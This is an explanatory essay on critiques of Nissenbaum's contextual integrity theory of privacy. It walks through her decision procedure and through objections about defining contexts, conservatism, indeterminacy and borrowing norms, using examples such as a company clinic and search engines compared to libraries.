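# Critiques of contextual integrity: defining contexts, conservatism and indeterminacy

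## How contextual integrity reaches a verdict

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 and has revised several times since. It holds that a flow of personal information respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting and violates privacy when it breaks them. A patient keeps her privacy when she tells her doctor about a drinking problem, but loses it if the doctor tells her neighbor. The theory has a wide academic following. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, list applications to legal doctrine, search engines, facial recognition and COVID-19 contact tracing. The theory's persistent critics say that nobody can tell where one social setting ends and the next begins, that it favors existing norms even when they are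 unjust, and that its last stage allows opposite verdicts on the same case. Each complaint concerns a particular stage of the procedure Nissenbaum uses to judge a new practice.

### The problem of privacy in public

The theory grew out of a puzzle about surveillance in public places. People who think of privacy as secrecy have little basis for objecting to a camera on a street corner, since any passer-by could see what it records. Nissenbaum (1998) credits her article from the previous year with introducing the concept of "privacy in public", and *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers the theory as a way to deal with the problem. Its everyday examples include shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics.

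Information that someone has already shared raises the same difficulty. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that it matters who observes it. She is responding to what she calls an uncomfortable truism, that a person whose shopping cart is visible to other shoppers has no ground for complaint when a data broker collects a record of its contents. A short essay by Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context*, makes the point with road tolls. A collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and could at best remember a few cars for a while. An electronic tag sends an identity number to a central database that also holds past trips and credit card details, and many other people can consult it. The driver is on a public road in both cases, so the distinction between public and private gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

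Nissenbaum responded by giving up that single distinction and supposing that every part of social life has its own rules about information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), an early commentary on the theory, quotes her claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow" and gives the example that a physician may ask a person's age but a bank teller may not.

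### The five parameters

Nissenbaum calls these rules informational norms, and a complete one has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is shared). When a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist, the patient is the subject, the doctor the sender, the cardiologist the recipient, and the heart readings the type of information. The transmission principle is confidentiality, so the cardiologist may not pass the readings on. Nissenbaum (2011) observes in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that patients accept this kind of sharing but would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold the same information to a marketing company.

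The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Examples include consent, reciprocity, legal compulsion and sale. Here Nissenbaum differs from those who define privacy as control over one's own information. She treats control as one possible condition among many, which suits some settings but not others, such as a courtroom where a witness answers under oath. The 2004 article used a slightly different scheme, with separate norms for the kind of information and for its distribution. Nissenbaum explains in the essay on road tolls that later attempts to formalize the theory showed that both served the same purpose, so she merged them into one norm with several parameters.

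### The procedure

The fullest statement of the procedure is the nine-step "decision heuristic" in Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, which the American research-networking consortium Internet2 excerpts at length on its website. Three of the steps describe the information flow and two evaluate it, so merging each group into a single step shortens the list to six without loss.

1. Describe the new practice as a flow of information, with a value for each of the five parameters. A description that omits one is ambiguous, and different people will fill the gap differently.
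2. Identify the context, meaning the structured social setting with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. The 2010 book advises a familiar level of generality, such as health care, and then a look at any narrower setting nested inside it, such as a teaching hospital.
3. Find the entrenched norm, the informational norm already settled in that context. Nissenbaum allows in 2019 that it may be a law or an unwritten expectation, strict or approximate, and that it may vary between cultures.
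4. Compare the new flow with the entrenched norm. If the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle have changed, flag the practice as a prima facie violation (a violation "at first sight"). The departure counts against the practice until someone has evaluated it.
5. Evaluate the practice against the norm it disturbs. The 2019 article has three layers here: the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context.
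6. Recommend for or against the practice. The entrenched norm stands unless the evaluation shows the new practice to be morally superior.

The fourth step does not always lead to the fifth. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider say the comparison may show that the flow conforms to the norm, that it breaches the norm, or that no existing norm covers it, which they call a lacuna. Only a breach or a lacuna leads to evaluation, so an analyst who follows their guide strictly never examines the merits of a practice that conforms to existing norms.

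### A clinic and an employer

Suppose a clinic starts sending a local company a monthly list of the appointments that the company's employees have kept. The clinic is the sender, the company's personnel office is the recipient, and the subjects are the employees who are patients at the clinic. The information consists of dates, times and the department visited, and the transmission principle is automatic reporting without telling the patient. Until now, the clinic kept these records to itself, and an employee who had to explain an absence brought in a note.

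The records exist because people came for treatment, so the context is health care. The entrenched norm there is confidentiality. Nissenbaum points out that medical professionals have sworn for centuries to keep their patients' conditions secret, and she names prospective employers, advertisers and the press among those the norm excludes. The clinic's list departs from that norm because it goes to a new recipient and because routine reporting has replaced confidentiality. Either change would be enough for a prima facie violation.

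The clinic might object that the list contains no diagnoses, or that the company already knew about the absences, but neither reply removes the flag. The type of information is only one of five parameters, and a column of dates beside the word "oncology" reveals a good deal anyway. Nissenbaum treats a violation as a "warning signal", a reason to investigate a new practice rather than condemn it outright, and she says the investigation may end in embracing the change.

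Evaluation begins with the interests on each side. Patients risk discrimination, embarrassment and lost job opportunities. The company wants to plan its shifts and catch people who falsely claim sick leave. Nissenbaum's version of the health care case includes employers who would like to hire the candidates with the best health prospects, and she accepts that a dispassionate analyst has to count their interests. Many privacy debates stop here, where the answer depends on whose losses weigh more.

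The next step is to consider general moral and political values, and the 2010 book directs attention to autonomy, power, justice, equality and democracy. A company already decides its workers' pay and promotion, and a record of their medical visits would add to its power over them. If a manager passes over a woman for promotion because the record shows her going to chemotherapy, she loses salary, and the manager has also treated her unfairly.

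The last layer is the purposes of the context, which Nissenbaum thinks the usual debate leaves out. Health care exists to cure illness and prevent its spread. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, and if they have an infectious disease, they endanger others too. The clinic's list therefore undermines the clinic's purpose, whatever one thinks of the balance between workers and employers. This verdict depends on a prediction about how patients behave, which Nissenbaum supports by reasoning, without figures on how many would stay away.

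These findings lead to a recommendation against the list, though it need not be a flat refusal. Kumar and colleagues turn the nine steps into guiding questions for researchers, and one question in the last step is what modifications or conditions an analyst should propose. If the clinic confirmed an appointment only when the patient asked it to, the flow would again depend on the patient's choice, much as it did with the note.

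A different recipient can reverse the result. Many doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials. This also departs from strict confidentiality, so the first four steps flag it just as they flag the clinic's list. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum still finds it acceptable because reporting serves the values of health care itself. She expressly does not rely on a general trade-off between the patient's interests and everyone else's. The two cases therefore differ only at the evaluation, mainly because of the purposes of the context.

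### Predicting resentment and judging wrong

Nissenbaum intends the procedure both to explain or predict what people will resent, which is its descriptive use, and to say whether a practice is wrong, which is its normative use (some writers call it prescriptive). Kumar and colleagues classify the steps up to the search for the entrenched norm as descriptive and everything after it as prescriptive.

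Most of the empirical work concerns description. Survey researchers write short vignettes, vary the parameters at random, and ask respondents how appropriate each flow seems. In the clinic example, a researcher could keep the appointment records constant, change the recipient from a specialist to an insurer to an employer, and see where approval drops. Nissenbaum reports that two large studies of this kind, which she ran with Kirsten Martin, found that all five parameters affected people's judgments. Interviews can show the same sensitivity. In an example about fitness trackers, Kumar and colleagues quote a user who would give the data to a doctor on request but would object if the doctor got it directly from Fitbit. The doctor gets the same information either way, but the sender and the condition for sharing it differ.

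Prediction is also useful in practice. Malkin (2023), in *Contextual Integrity, Explained*, an introduction for engineers and designers, describes the public anger that followed the news that contractors had been listening to recordings from voice assistants. The companies believed they were largely free to use recordings that customers had already shared with them, but many customers had thought of the exchanges as fleeting. Malkin suggests that the companies might have avoided the scandals by checking the new flow of information against what people expected.

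However, whether people resent a practice does not settle whether it is wrong. Some patients will resent a doctor who reports their infection, though Nissenbaum thinks the doctor is right to do it. Conversely, workers might be so used to company doctors who talk to the manager that they no longer mind, but a survey finding this would not show that the arrangement was fair. An analyst needs the evaluative step to get from "people will object to this" to "this is wrong". Nissenbaum makes a similar point in 2019, arguing that a theory that always upheld entrenched norms would be merely descriptive, with no means of judging either the norms or the practices that challenge them. Good survey results therefore support the claim that the procedure tracks people's expectations, but leave open whether its verdicts are correct.

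### Where the objections enter

The problem of defining contexts arises at step 2, when the analyst identifies the context. The clinic example assumed that the context was health care. Most Americans get their health insurance through an employer, as Kumar and colleagues note, so health care and employment overlap in the United States in ways they may not elsewhere. Suppose the company also owns the clinic and runs it on the factory floor. If the context is employment, a record of when staff left their posts looks like ordinary attendance data, and the personnel office is its usual recipient. The analyst therefore has to individuate contexts (say where one ends and another begins) before searching for norms. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) calls "context" "mercilessly ambiguous", though she argues for reading it as a social domain.

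Steps 3 and 4 make the analysis conservative because they use the entrenched norm as the benchmark. If the clinic had been sending its list to the company for fifty years, the practice would have conformed to the norm, and under the rule in the online glossary the analysis would have stopped. Evaluation begins only when a new practice departs from the old one, and even then the old one starts with an advantage. Nissenbaum concedes that her approach "remains conservative" in this sense, and she defends the presumption in favor of entrenched norms because, she argues, they usually embody a settled compromise.

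Analysts can reach opposite verdicts at step 5, the evaluation. Malkin grants that the judgments made there are subjective and open to dispute, and Nissenbaum writes that the purposes of a context are often its most contested feature. People who agree that medicine should cure disease still disagree over whether prevention matters more than cure, or the individual patient more than the average health of the population. Suppose the company in the example runs a bus fleet and the list covers only drivers' visits to a sleep clinic. An analyst who puts patients' trust first will reject the list, and one who puts preventing injury first may accept it, though both have followed every step. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, meaning that the theory, correctly applied, permits more than one verdict on the same case.

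## What counts as a context, and who decides

In Nissenbaum's procedure, the analyst chooses a context at step 2 and relies on it twice afterwards. At step 3 it determines which entrenched norm serves as the benchmark, and at step 5 it supplies the purposes for judging a departure from that norm. A doubtful choice therefore affects the rest of the analysis. The individuation objection is that the theory offers no reliable way to make this choice in the cases people actually dispute. The milder form of the objection is that contexts have vague borders. The more serious form is that one flow of information can belong fully to two contexts with conflicting norms, and that the people involved often have an interest in which one the analyst picks.

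### Where the concept comes from

Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a social sphere, such as education, health care, politics, religion or family life. In her 2015 article, she lists roles, activities, norms, purposes, values and an institutional structure among its usual parts. Purposes do the most to distinguish one sphere from another. Sebastian Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum illustrate this in their 2017 survey of computer science research (reprinted as a chapter of Benthall's 2018 *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*) with the example of a school, which nobody could describe properly without saying what it is for.

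The idea of a context has several sources in social theory. In *Spheres of Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different social goods call for different rules of distribution. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified, and it is unjust for people to use their wealth in one good, usually money, to obtain the others. Nissenbaum extended this argument to information, so that an employer who may see a worker's references has no claim to his medical records. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described society as a set of fields, each with its own rules, in which people compete for money, connections and recognition. The philosopher Theodore Schatzki starts from practices such as teaching or cooking, which are held together by shared understandings, rules and ends.

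Nissenbaum takes from this literature the claim that social life is divided into distinct parts, each with its own roles, purposes and norms. She says most accounts agree on this, but they would draw the divisions differently. A university belongs to Walzer's sphere of education. For Bourdieu it is part of an academic field whose members compete for reputation, and on Schatzki's approach lecturing, grading and running a laboratory could each be a separate practice. The theorists give good reason to think that contexts exist, but much less reason to accept any particular list of them.

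The account is also somewhat circular. According to the 2015 article, the roles and types of information in a norm come from the context, so "patient" and "diagnosis" belong to health care. Yet in a later passage that Kumar and colleagues quote, Nissenbaum says that roles, activities and purposes constitute a context and do not merely exist inside it. An analyst therefore has to know the context to name the roles, and has to know the roles to identify the context. This does no harm in an ordinary consultation, where the examination table, the questions about pain and the prescription all point to health care, and the analyst can start with a guess and confirm it. It becomes a problem when half of the evidence points elsewhere, as in a clinic owned by an employer.

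### Four meanings in the American debate

In February 2012, the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The third of its seven principles, "Respect for Context", called for companies to handle personal data in keeping with the setting where people had supplied it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cautiously welcomed the document, and Google also expressed support. Nissenbaum suspected that these old opponents agreed only because they understood "context" differently. She found four meanings of the word in the public comments and official papers surrounding the bill: a technology platform, a business model, an industry sector and a social domain.

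If the context is the platform, any information flow the platform makes possible respects that context. Nissenbaum objects that this treats what a system can do as what it ought to do. When web users became able to delete tracking cookies, trackers found workarounds such as browser fingerprinting, which recognizes a browser by its settings. Nobody would have grounds to complain about this if the platform were the context. She points out that a doctor owes a patient the same confidentiality on the telephone as in the office, and that people could reasonably expect the fitness tracker Fitbit to treat its data differently from Uber, though both reach users through a phone app.

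The business reading has a similar defect. A shop that delivers goods needs the buyer's address and payment details, but the sale does not settle how long the shop may keep them or whom it may give them to. If the shop's business model defines the context, the shop answers these questions for itself, and any profitable use counts as respectful. Nissenbaum sees this reasoning in a comment by Google that new services rapidly change what consumers expect, which implies that a service can hardly violate expectations it shapes.

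A sector is a better candidate because a group of firms makes the rules, so no single firm can write them to suit itself. American privacy law already works this way, with separate statutes for medical records, credit reports and banking. But the largest firms may still dominate the rule-making, and in the "information sector" the companies that collect data would set the limits on collection. Counting education, religion, politics and the family as sectors too could repair the idea, and Nissenbaum observes that sectors would then come close to her social domains.

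She applies the four readings to a federal statute that forbids telephone companies to listen to calls except when necessary to run the service or protect their property. On the platform reading, a company could listen to whatever its equipment lets it hear. On the business reading, it could scan conversations for shopping interests or sell access to them. On the sector reading, the rules would probably be milder, since firms want to keep their customers. On the social reading, an analyst asks what telephone calls contribute to the rest of life. People who fear eavesdropping may avoid intimate or political conversation, and businesses may avoid discussing their plans, so the statute's narrow exception seems right to her. She adds that she is describing what each reading would permit, not predicting that companies would go so far.

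Nissenbaum defends the fourth reading by its consequences, without claiming that it is the correct meaning of an ambiguous word. She argues that a standard a company sets for itself can never show that the company has done wrong. This is a strong reason to reject the platform and business readings, but a weaker answer to the individuation objection, because the readings she rejects draw clearer boundaries between contexts. It is easy to tell Facebook from Gmail, but much harder to say whether a message between a landlord and a tenant who attend the same church belongs to commerce, home life or religion.

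### What computer scientists mean by "context"

Researchers who cite Nissenbaum have not settled on what she means by "context" either. For the 2017 survey, Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum coded how twenty computer science papers that invoke contextual integrity used the word. They recorded whether a context was an abstract type, like hospitals in general, or a concrete situation, like one hospital in Manhattan. They also recorded whether it was social or technical, whether norms formed part of it or the word merely described circumstances, whether it was stable or arose from interaction, and whether researchers defined it in advance or inferred it from data.

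For Nissenbaum, a context is abstract, social and normative. By a count of the published codes, only three of the twenty papers match her on all three points, and she was an author of the earliest. Eleven use "context" descriptively, with no norms built in.

Part of the explanation is that "context" already had a technical use. In ubiquitous computing, the study of computers embedded in everyday objects, a context is information about a user's situation, such as location, identity and nearby devices. In one of the surveyed papers, Wijesekera and colleagues used software on the Android phones of 36 people to log 27 million requests by apps for protected data in a week, three quarters of them from apps the user could not see at the time. Their contextual factors included whether the app was visible and whether the screen was on. These factors predict well whether a request will surprise the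 user. But they would not distinguish a diary app from a taxi app if both asked for the user's location while the screen was off, although people might expect very different treatment from each.

Benthall and his co-authors avoid calling uses of "context" that differ from the theory's wrong, and they treat several as hints for improving the theory. Their survey is evidence of confusion about the word, though contexts themselves may still be clear. But people who build systems on the theory need a definition they can apply, and most of them used a different one.

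### Vague borders and nested contexts

Suppose a pharmacist at a barbecue looks at a neighbor's rash and suggests a cream. It is hard to say whether this is health care or friendship, and so whether she may mention the rash to her husband. A defender of contextual integrity can reply that a context can have clear central cases even if its borders are vague. A hospital consultation is still health care even if the barbecue is hard to classify, and an analyst can settle the central cases first. Nissenbaum herself expects some settings to have more norms than others. She contrasts a court of law, a stock exchange and a hospital, which have many rules about information, with a party, a shopping mall and a beauty parlor, where explicit norms cover few of the possible flows.

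The same reply works for settings that change from minute to minute. The computer scientist Paul Dourish, whose work the 2017 survey discusses, argued that contexts arise from what people do, rather than simply containing it. Two colleagues can go from discussing a budget to discussing a divorce and back without leaving the room. Listeners usually notice the shift, and they know to leave the divorce out of the minutes.

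Nesting is also manageable in principle, since the analyst can begin with health care and then look at the teaching hospital within it. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), a progress note on a website for cyber-physical systems research, describes how the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, with guidance from Nissenbaum, began to work out a formal account of how small contexts make up larger ones. Their working hypothesis was that the values of a sub-context may come from the purpose of the context above it. According to the note, the project aimed to produce a reference model because earlier work had interpreted "context" in many ways.

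The hypothesis suits a hierarchy in which each small context has one parent, but many settings have two. Kumar and colleagues point out that a teaching hospital is also part of education, and that teachers experience their school as a place of employment. They advise researchers to look for meaningful overlaps between the information types, activities and purposes in their data, and they accept that a study may find several overlapping contexts. That advice is sensible for describing a practice, but an analyst who has to judge the practice still needs to know which norm applies.

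### A nurse in a company clinic

Suppose an industrial bakery employs a nurse to run an on-site clinic. A man who works on the dough mixers comes in wheezing and shows her a letter in which his own doctor diagnoses asthma and attributes it to flour dust. The nurse tells the production manager that the man has asthma, without asking him first. The worker is the subject, the nurse the sender, the manager the recipient, and the diagnosis the type of information.

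If the analyst classes the setting as health care, the nurse is a clinician and the man is her patient. The entrenched norm is confidentiality, so the disclosure is a prima facie violation. At the evaluation stage, the analyst will probably judge the disclosure unjustified, because workers who expect the nurse to break confidentiality will hide a cough until it is serious.

If the context is the workplace, the nurse is an employee who reports to a manager something that affects staffing and safety. If supervisors at the bakery have always received such reports, the flow conforms to the norm. Under the guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, the analysis ends there, before anyone considers how the disclosure affects the man's willingness to see a nurse.

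The analyst might instead treat occupational medicine as a context of its own. Its practitioners commonly follow a rule that the employer may learn whether a worker is fit for a task and what restrictions he needs, but not the diagnosis. Under this rule, the nurse could have said that he should avoid flour dust, but she should not have named the illness.

| Context chosen | Entrenched norm | "He has asthma" | "Keep him away from flour dust" |
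|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Clinicians keep what patients tell them confidential | Prima facie violation | Prima facie violation, unless he agrees |
| Workplace | Staff report what affects the work | Conforms | Conforms |
| Occupational medicine | Employer learns of restrictions but not of diagnoses | Prima facie violation | Conforms |

The bakery case, unlike the barbecue, falls clearly within more than one context. The nurse is clearly treating a patient, and she is also clearly an employee who speaks to a manager about work, so the reply about clear centers does not help. Still, the three readings disagree less than their number might suggest. Passing on the diagnosis was wrong on two of them and acceptable only on the workplace reading.

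Occupational medicine seems the best choice, since practitioners developed its norm for this predicament. That suggests a rule of preferring the narrowest context that fits. But the bakery could then claim that its own wellness program is an even narrower context, in which nurses share diagnoses with managers. This would bring back the business-model reading that Nissenbaum rejected. To block it, the analyst has to require that a context be recognized well beyond a single firm. An old profession like occupational medicine meets that requirement, but it is unclear whether newer arrangements do.

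The hypothesis about parent contexts also does not settle what occupational medicine is for. The field inherits the purpose of curing illness from health care and the purpose of getting work done safely from employment. These purposes usually coincide, but they conflict if the man begs the nurse to say nothing because a transfer away from the mixers would cost him his night-shift bonus.

### Platforms that blur contexts

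The contexts in the bakery overlap, but each still has its own norms. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that social media are more troubling because they span friendship, the workplace and public debate without clearly belonging to any of them, which leaves people confused about which norms to apply. He suspects this confusion explains some of what has gone wrong on social media.

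Contextual integrity can account for a platform that serves many contexts. In 2010, Google launched a social network called Buzz through Gmail, provoking an outcry. Nissenbaum attributes the outcry to Google's failure to recognize that email serves many separate social contexts. A woman's messages to her doctor, her employer and her former husband each fall under familiar norms, and a network built from all her correspondents mixes those contexts. The theory explains the anger well here because the contexts are still distinct.

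The harder case is a single message with a mixed audience. Suppose a teacher posts a rude joke about the mayor, and her readers include her sister, her head teacher and several pupils' parents. Her sister reads it as a joke between relatives, the head teacher as an employee's conduct, and a parent who dislikes the mayor as a contribution to local politics. If the head teacher forwards the post to the school board, it is unclear which norm he has broken, if any.

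Software designers have had to settle such cases. Criado and Such, whose paper is among the twenty in the 2017 survey, designed an agent that warns users of social networks before they share something inappropriate. The agent infers contexts from patterns of communication and assigns a message that reaches several contexts to the one with the most recipients. This rule gives a definite answer, but it would treat the teacher's post as a message among friends if enough friends could see it, even though the head teacher is the reader who can harm her career.

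The company that runs the network also receives every post. Benthall and his co-authors complain that Criado and Such leave the company out of their analysis, and they tentatively propose an "operator context", with roles and norms for whoever runs the infrastructure. This would cover what the company does with the teacher's joke, but it would not help with the head teacher.

Van de Poel concludes that social media might need new norms, quite distinct from the existing ones. He also asks whether people should want technology to erase the distinctions between spheres at all, or whether those distinctions are crucial to well-being and justice. This question goes back to Walzer, who argued that separating the spheres protects people from those who dominate one of them. On that view, blurring the boundary between two spheres might harm people even where nobody can identify a broken norm in either.

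The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill replied in 2023 to van de Poel, who had commented on her proposal to extend contextual integrity from privacy to technological change in general. In her version, the analyst also examines the ends of individuals and society, and norms that apply across contexts. She regards contexts as nested and existing at different scales, so a whole society can count as one. If blurring two smaller contexts undermines ends that people share, there is a violation at the level of society.

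This reply answers van de Poel's worry that an analyst would have no way to criticize blurring as such. It helps less in the teacher's case, because an analyst judging the forwarded post would have to know which shared ends suffer and how much, and people agree far less about the ends of a society than about those of a hospital. The reply also depends on O'Neill's own definition of integrity, which a defender of the privacy theory would first have to adopt. By that definition, a context has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the shared ends of its participants.

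Some blurred settings eventually develop their own norms. Nissenbaum gives the example of the telephone, which brought new parties, such as operators and telephone companies, into private conversation. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that wiretapping without a warrant was constitutional, and in 1967 it reversed itself. She explains that telephone calls had by then become integral to social life. The outcome is encouraging, but it took almost forty years, and callers had little constitutional protection in the meantime.

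### Four descriptions of one search

Sometimes the parties understand the situation but describe its context differently. Legal critics of the theory make this point with a Google search. A man who types "bankruptcy lawyer" into the search box would say he is looking into a private matter, and some of the theory's defenders agree, since they liken search engines to libraries. Google would probably say he is a customer of a free, ad-funded service, or even that his attention is the product. A debt-relief company that buys ads sees a shopper who has announced what he wants. The lawyer whose website appears in the results sees a reader and perhaps a client, and would like to know how he found her.

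These descriptions are all accurate, if incomplete, but they imply different norms. A librarian should not tell anyone what the man has been reading, whereas a market trader who hears a shopper ask for something is expected to offer it. So if the debt-relief company learns of the search, the choice of description determines whether it has intruded on a confidential inquiry or responded to a request.

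Nissenbaum answers one side of this dispute by arguing that business interests cannot be the "sole arbiters" of context, so Google cannot win the argument by writing its preferred description into its terms of service. The critics accept this principle but apply it to the user as well. All participants help to make a social context what it is, so the user cannot be the sole arbiter either. Nissenbaum's reply rules out definition by one party, but it gives a judge no method for choosing among the four descriptions.

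A defender can narrow the choice a little. A context in Nissenbaum's sense is a social domain with purposes that people recognize, and no such domain includes the role of "product", so that description drops out. The shopper's remains, because commerce is as much a social domain as research is. Nissenbaum also says that experts in each area, not privacy specialists, are best placed to discover its norms. This is good advice once the area is known, but in the dispute over the search, a librarian and an advertising executive would both qualify as experts, each in the context that the other side denies.

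Another possible repair is to give priority to the person the information is about. That would favor the man looking for a lawyer, but it would not always produce a single description, since he may use the same search box an hour later to buy shoes. It would also change the theory by making a context one participant's view of the situation, whereas Nissenbaum meant a structure that the participants share.

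### Contexts as political fields

In *Contexts are Political*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that disputes over contexts are normal and that contextual integrity needs a better account of them. They think the theory makes contexts look too stable and too benign, as if norms were a collective achievement. They propose returning to Bourdieu and to the sociologist Neil Fligstein, who describes a field as a contest between incumbents, who dominate it, and challengers, who try to change its rules in their own favor. On this account, norms last because powerful people maintain them, so an analyst should ask whom a context serves and who would gain if its norms changed.

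This changes the analysis of the Google search. Google benefits if people regard searching as commerce, and if it succeeds in persuading them, the norms of commerce will apply. Benthall and Haynes describe companies that route information from clinics, city squares and homes through their own data centers as challengers of this kind, who want other fields to serve economic ends. They object to treating the technology as neutral, as if it had upset some norms by accident.

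Benthall and Haynes also doubt that the theory as it stands can deal with information that crosses between contexts. Platforms by definition underlie several contexts, but an analyst consults the norms of one context at a time. The two suggest that a general data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, arguably addresses such flows because its protections do not depend on identifying a social sphere. But such rules tend to rely on the purpose for which a company collected the data, and Nissenbaum warned in 2015 that purpose is a wild card if the collector can specify any purpose it likes. A law can meet this objection by limiting which purposes are legitimate, and legislators then face some of the questions about an activity's proper ends that contexts were meant to settle.

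Their proposal is short and has no worked case, but it is relevant to the bakery. The company put the clinic on its own premises, hired the nurse and decided whom she reports to. When the production manager says that the man's asthma is a workplace matter, he is appealing to a boundary that his own employer drew without giving the workers a say. An analyst who asks whom that boundary serves will be slower to accept that the context is the workplace, and so slower to conclude that there is nothing to evaluate.

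Benthall and Haynes concede that a theorist who adopts their approach can no longer claim that contextual norms express the general will of society, a claim that was part of the reason for treating those norms as a benchmark. They hope that democratic regulation can make the dominant group in each field answer to the public. Even then, knowing who benefits from a boundary doesn't establish where it should run. Medical confidentiality, for example, benefits doctors, whose standing depends partly on keeping secrets, but it also benefits patients.

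## Finding a comparison for a new practice

Some new practices have no settled norms. When search engines began to log what people typed, no norm governed what the companies could do with the logs, so an analyst at step 3 of Nissenbaum's procedure would have had no benchmark. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this gap a lacuna. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum filled it by borrowing norms from an older, familiar context that resembled the new one. Her critics reply that an analyst has no good reason to trust a borrowed norm, and that choosing a different comparison context can reverse the verdict.

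### Search engines and libraries

Nissenbaum's main example of borrowing is a comparison between search engines and public libraries. The philosopher Alexandra Prégent reconstructs this comparison step by step and then attacks it in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), where "CI" stands for contextual integrity.

Search engine companies track individual search queries. Nissenbaum places this new practice in the context of the Web and looks for an older setting where people did much the same thing. She chooses the library because it and the Web are both "public repositories of knowledge and information". The nearest equivalent of a query is a search in the library's catalogue or reference books, together with the reader's borrowing record.

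She can then match the parameters. In the library, the reader is both sender and subject, the librarian is the recipient, and the type of information is what the reader looked up. The transmission principle is strict confidentiality, which Nissenbaum takes mainly from the Library Bill of Rights, a statement of principles for American librarians. On the Web, the searcher replaces the reader and the search company replaces the librarian, but the company decides for itself how long to keep the record and what to do with it.

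A woman who wants to know about syphilis can ask a librarian, who shows her the right shelf and tells nobody. If she searches online instead, the search engine may store her query with the time and a number that identifies her browser. If we compare the search engine to a library, the company is allowed to use her query to find pages for her, but it commits a prima facie violation if it passes the query on. Nissenbaum concludes that confidentiality rules like the librarians' should govern web searches.

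The comparison also suggests which purposes to use in the evaluative step. Nissenbaum describes the library's purpose as educating citizens through free access to books and letting them explore ideas without constraint. People who expect their reading or searches to be exposed will avoid some books and questions.

### Whether a norm keeps its authority when it moves

Prégent's first objection, which she calls the problem of invalid comparison, starts from Nissenbaum's own account of why norms deserve respect. Each context has its own history and purposes, and its informational norms developed along with it in a particular society. Library confidentiality is a good benchmark for libraries because readers and librarians shaped it there to serve the library's purposes. Prégent argues that if the norm gets its authority this way, it loses that authority when an analyst applies it to the Web.

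She would therefore limit the procedure to comparisons within one context. If a library replaces its paper records with a standalone computer, an analyst may judge the computer by the norms for paper records. She also sees no difficulty in judging a virtual assistant for doctors by the existing norms of health care.

A defender can answer that a norm can apply in any setting where the reason for it still holds, since people often extend rules to new cases on that basis. Library confidentiality protects people who look up embarrassing or unpopular things, and the woman with the question about syphilis needs that protection at least as much at home as at the library desk.

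This seems enough to defend the library comparison, but it weakens what the comparison can prove. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of entrenched norms because they usually reflect a settled compromise between the interests involved. Advertisers pay for search engines, but they had no part in the compromise between librarians and readers. A norm borrowed from the library can therefore give an analyst a reason to suspect the search company, but the company's practice shouldn't face the same presumption it would face in a library.

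Prégent's limit also depends on how an analyst defines contexts. If libraries and search engines both belong to a wider context of research, comparing them stays within one context. She proposes to make the context an extra parameter that must stay the same while the actors, the type of information and the transmission principle change. But an analyst could satisfy this rule by describing the context broadly enough, and Prégent expressly sets aside the problem of contexts within contexts.

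### Newspapers, magazines and library cards

Besides libraries, Prégent lists newspapers, magazines, radio, television news and the Yellow Pages as public repositories of knowledge, and she says open access is the governing principle for these sources. By that standard, the search companies' tracking does not appear to depart from any norm, so the analyst would not flag it and nobody would evaluate it. Prégent worries that honest analysts will disagree and that dishonest ones will choose whichever comparison gives them the answer they want.

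Her newspaper example is weaker than it looks because open access covers what a newspaper prints, whereas the dispute over search logs concerns information about the reader. A library's books are also open to everyone, but its borrowing records are confidential.

A company's lawyer could make a better case by comparing web searches to magazine subscriptions. Publishers have long rented their subscriber lists to advertisers, so someone who subscribed to a gardening magazine might receive seed catalogues in the mail. If typing a query is like subscribing, a search company that sells its users' interests to advertisers is following an established practice. This comparison matches the library one in the respects that matter, because both involve information about a reader that reveals what he likes to read. It supports Prégent's conclusion better than her own example does.

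Even people who agree that a search engine is like a library can find that the comparison brings in norms they don't want. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis describes having to hand over his driver's license to get his son a library card, and notes that giving a false ID would have been a felony. If a search engine is like a library, he argues, Google could require proof of identity before anyone ran a search. It might even complain that people who search anonymously violate its privacy.

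A library asks for identification because it lends books and wants them back, but a search engine lends nothing. Using a search engine is closer to consulting an encyclopedia in the library, which people can often do without a card. An analyst who asks what each rule is for can therefore apply the library's confidentiality rule to search engines without its identification rule.

To give this answer, however, the analyst has to judge which of the library's norms have reasons that also apply to the new practice. Finding the entrenched norm was supposed to be a descriptive step, done before any evaluation. If the norm is borrowed from another context, some evaluation has to happen at step 3, before the three layers of step 5.

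### Two rules for the same library records

Prégent's second objection, which she calls the problem of the prevailing norm, would apply even if search engines were libraries. A context often has several norms that could serve as the benchmark, and she says the procedure gives no reliable way to pick the one that deserves to prevail. She cites the sociologist James Rule, who thinks that even reasonable observers have almost no chance of agreeing on one.

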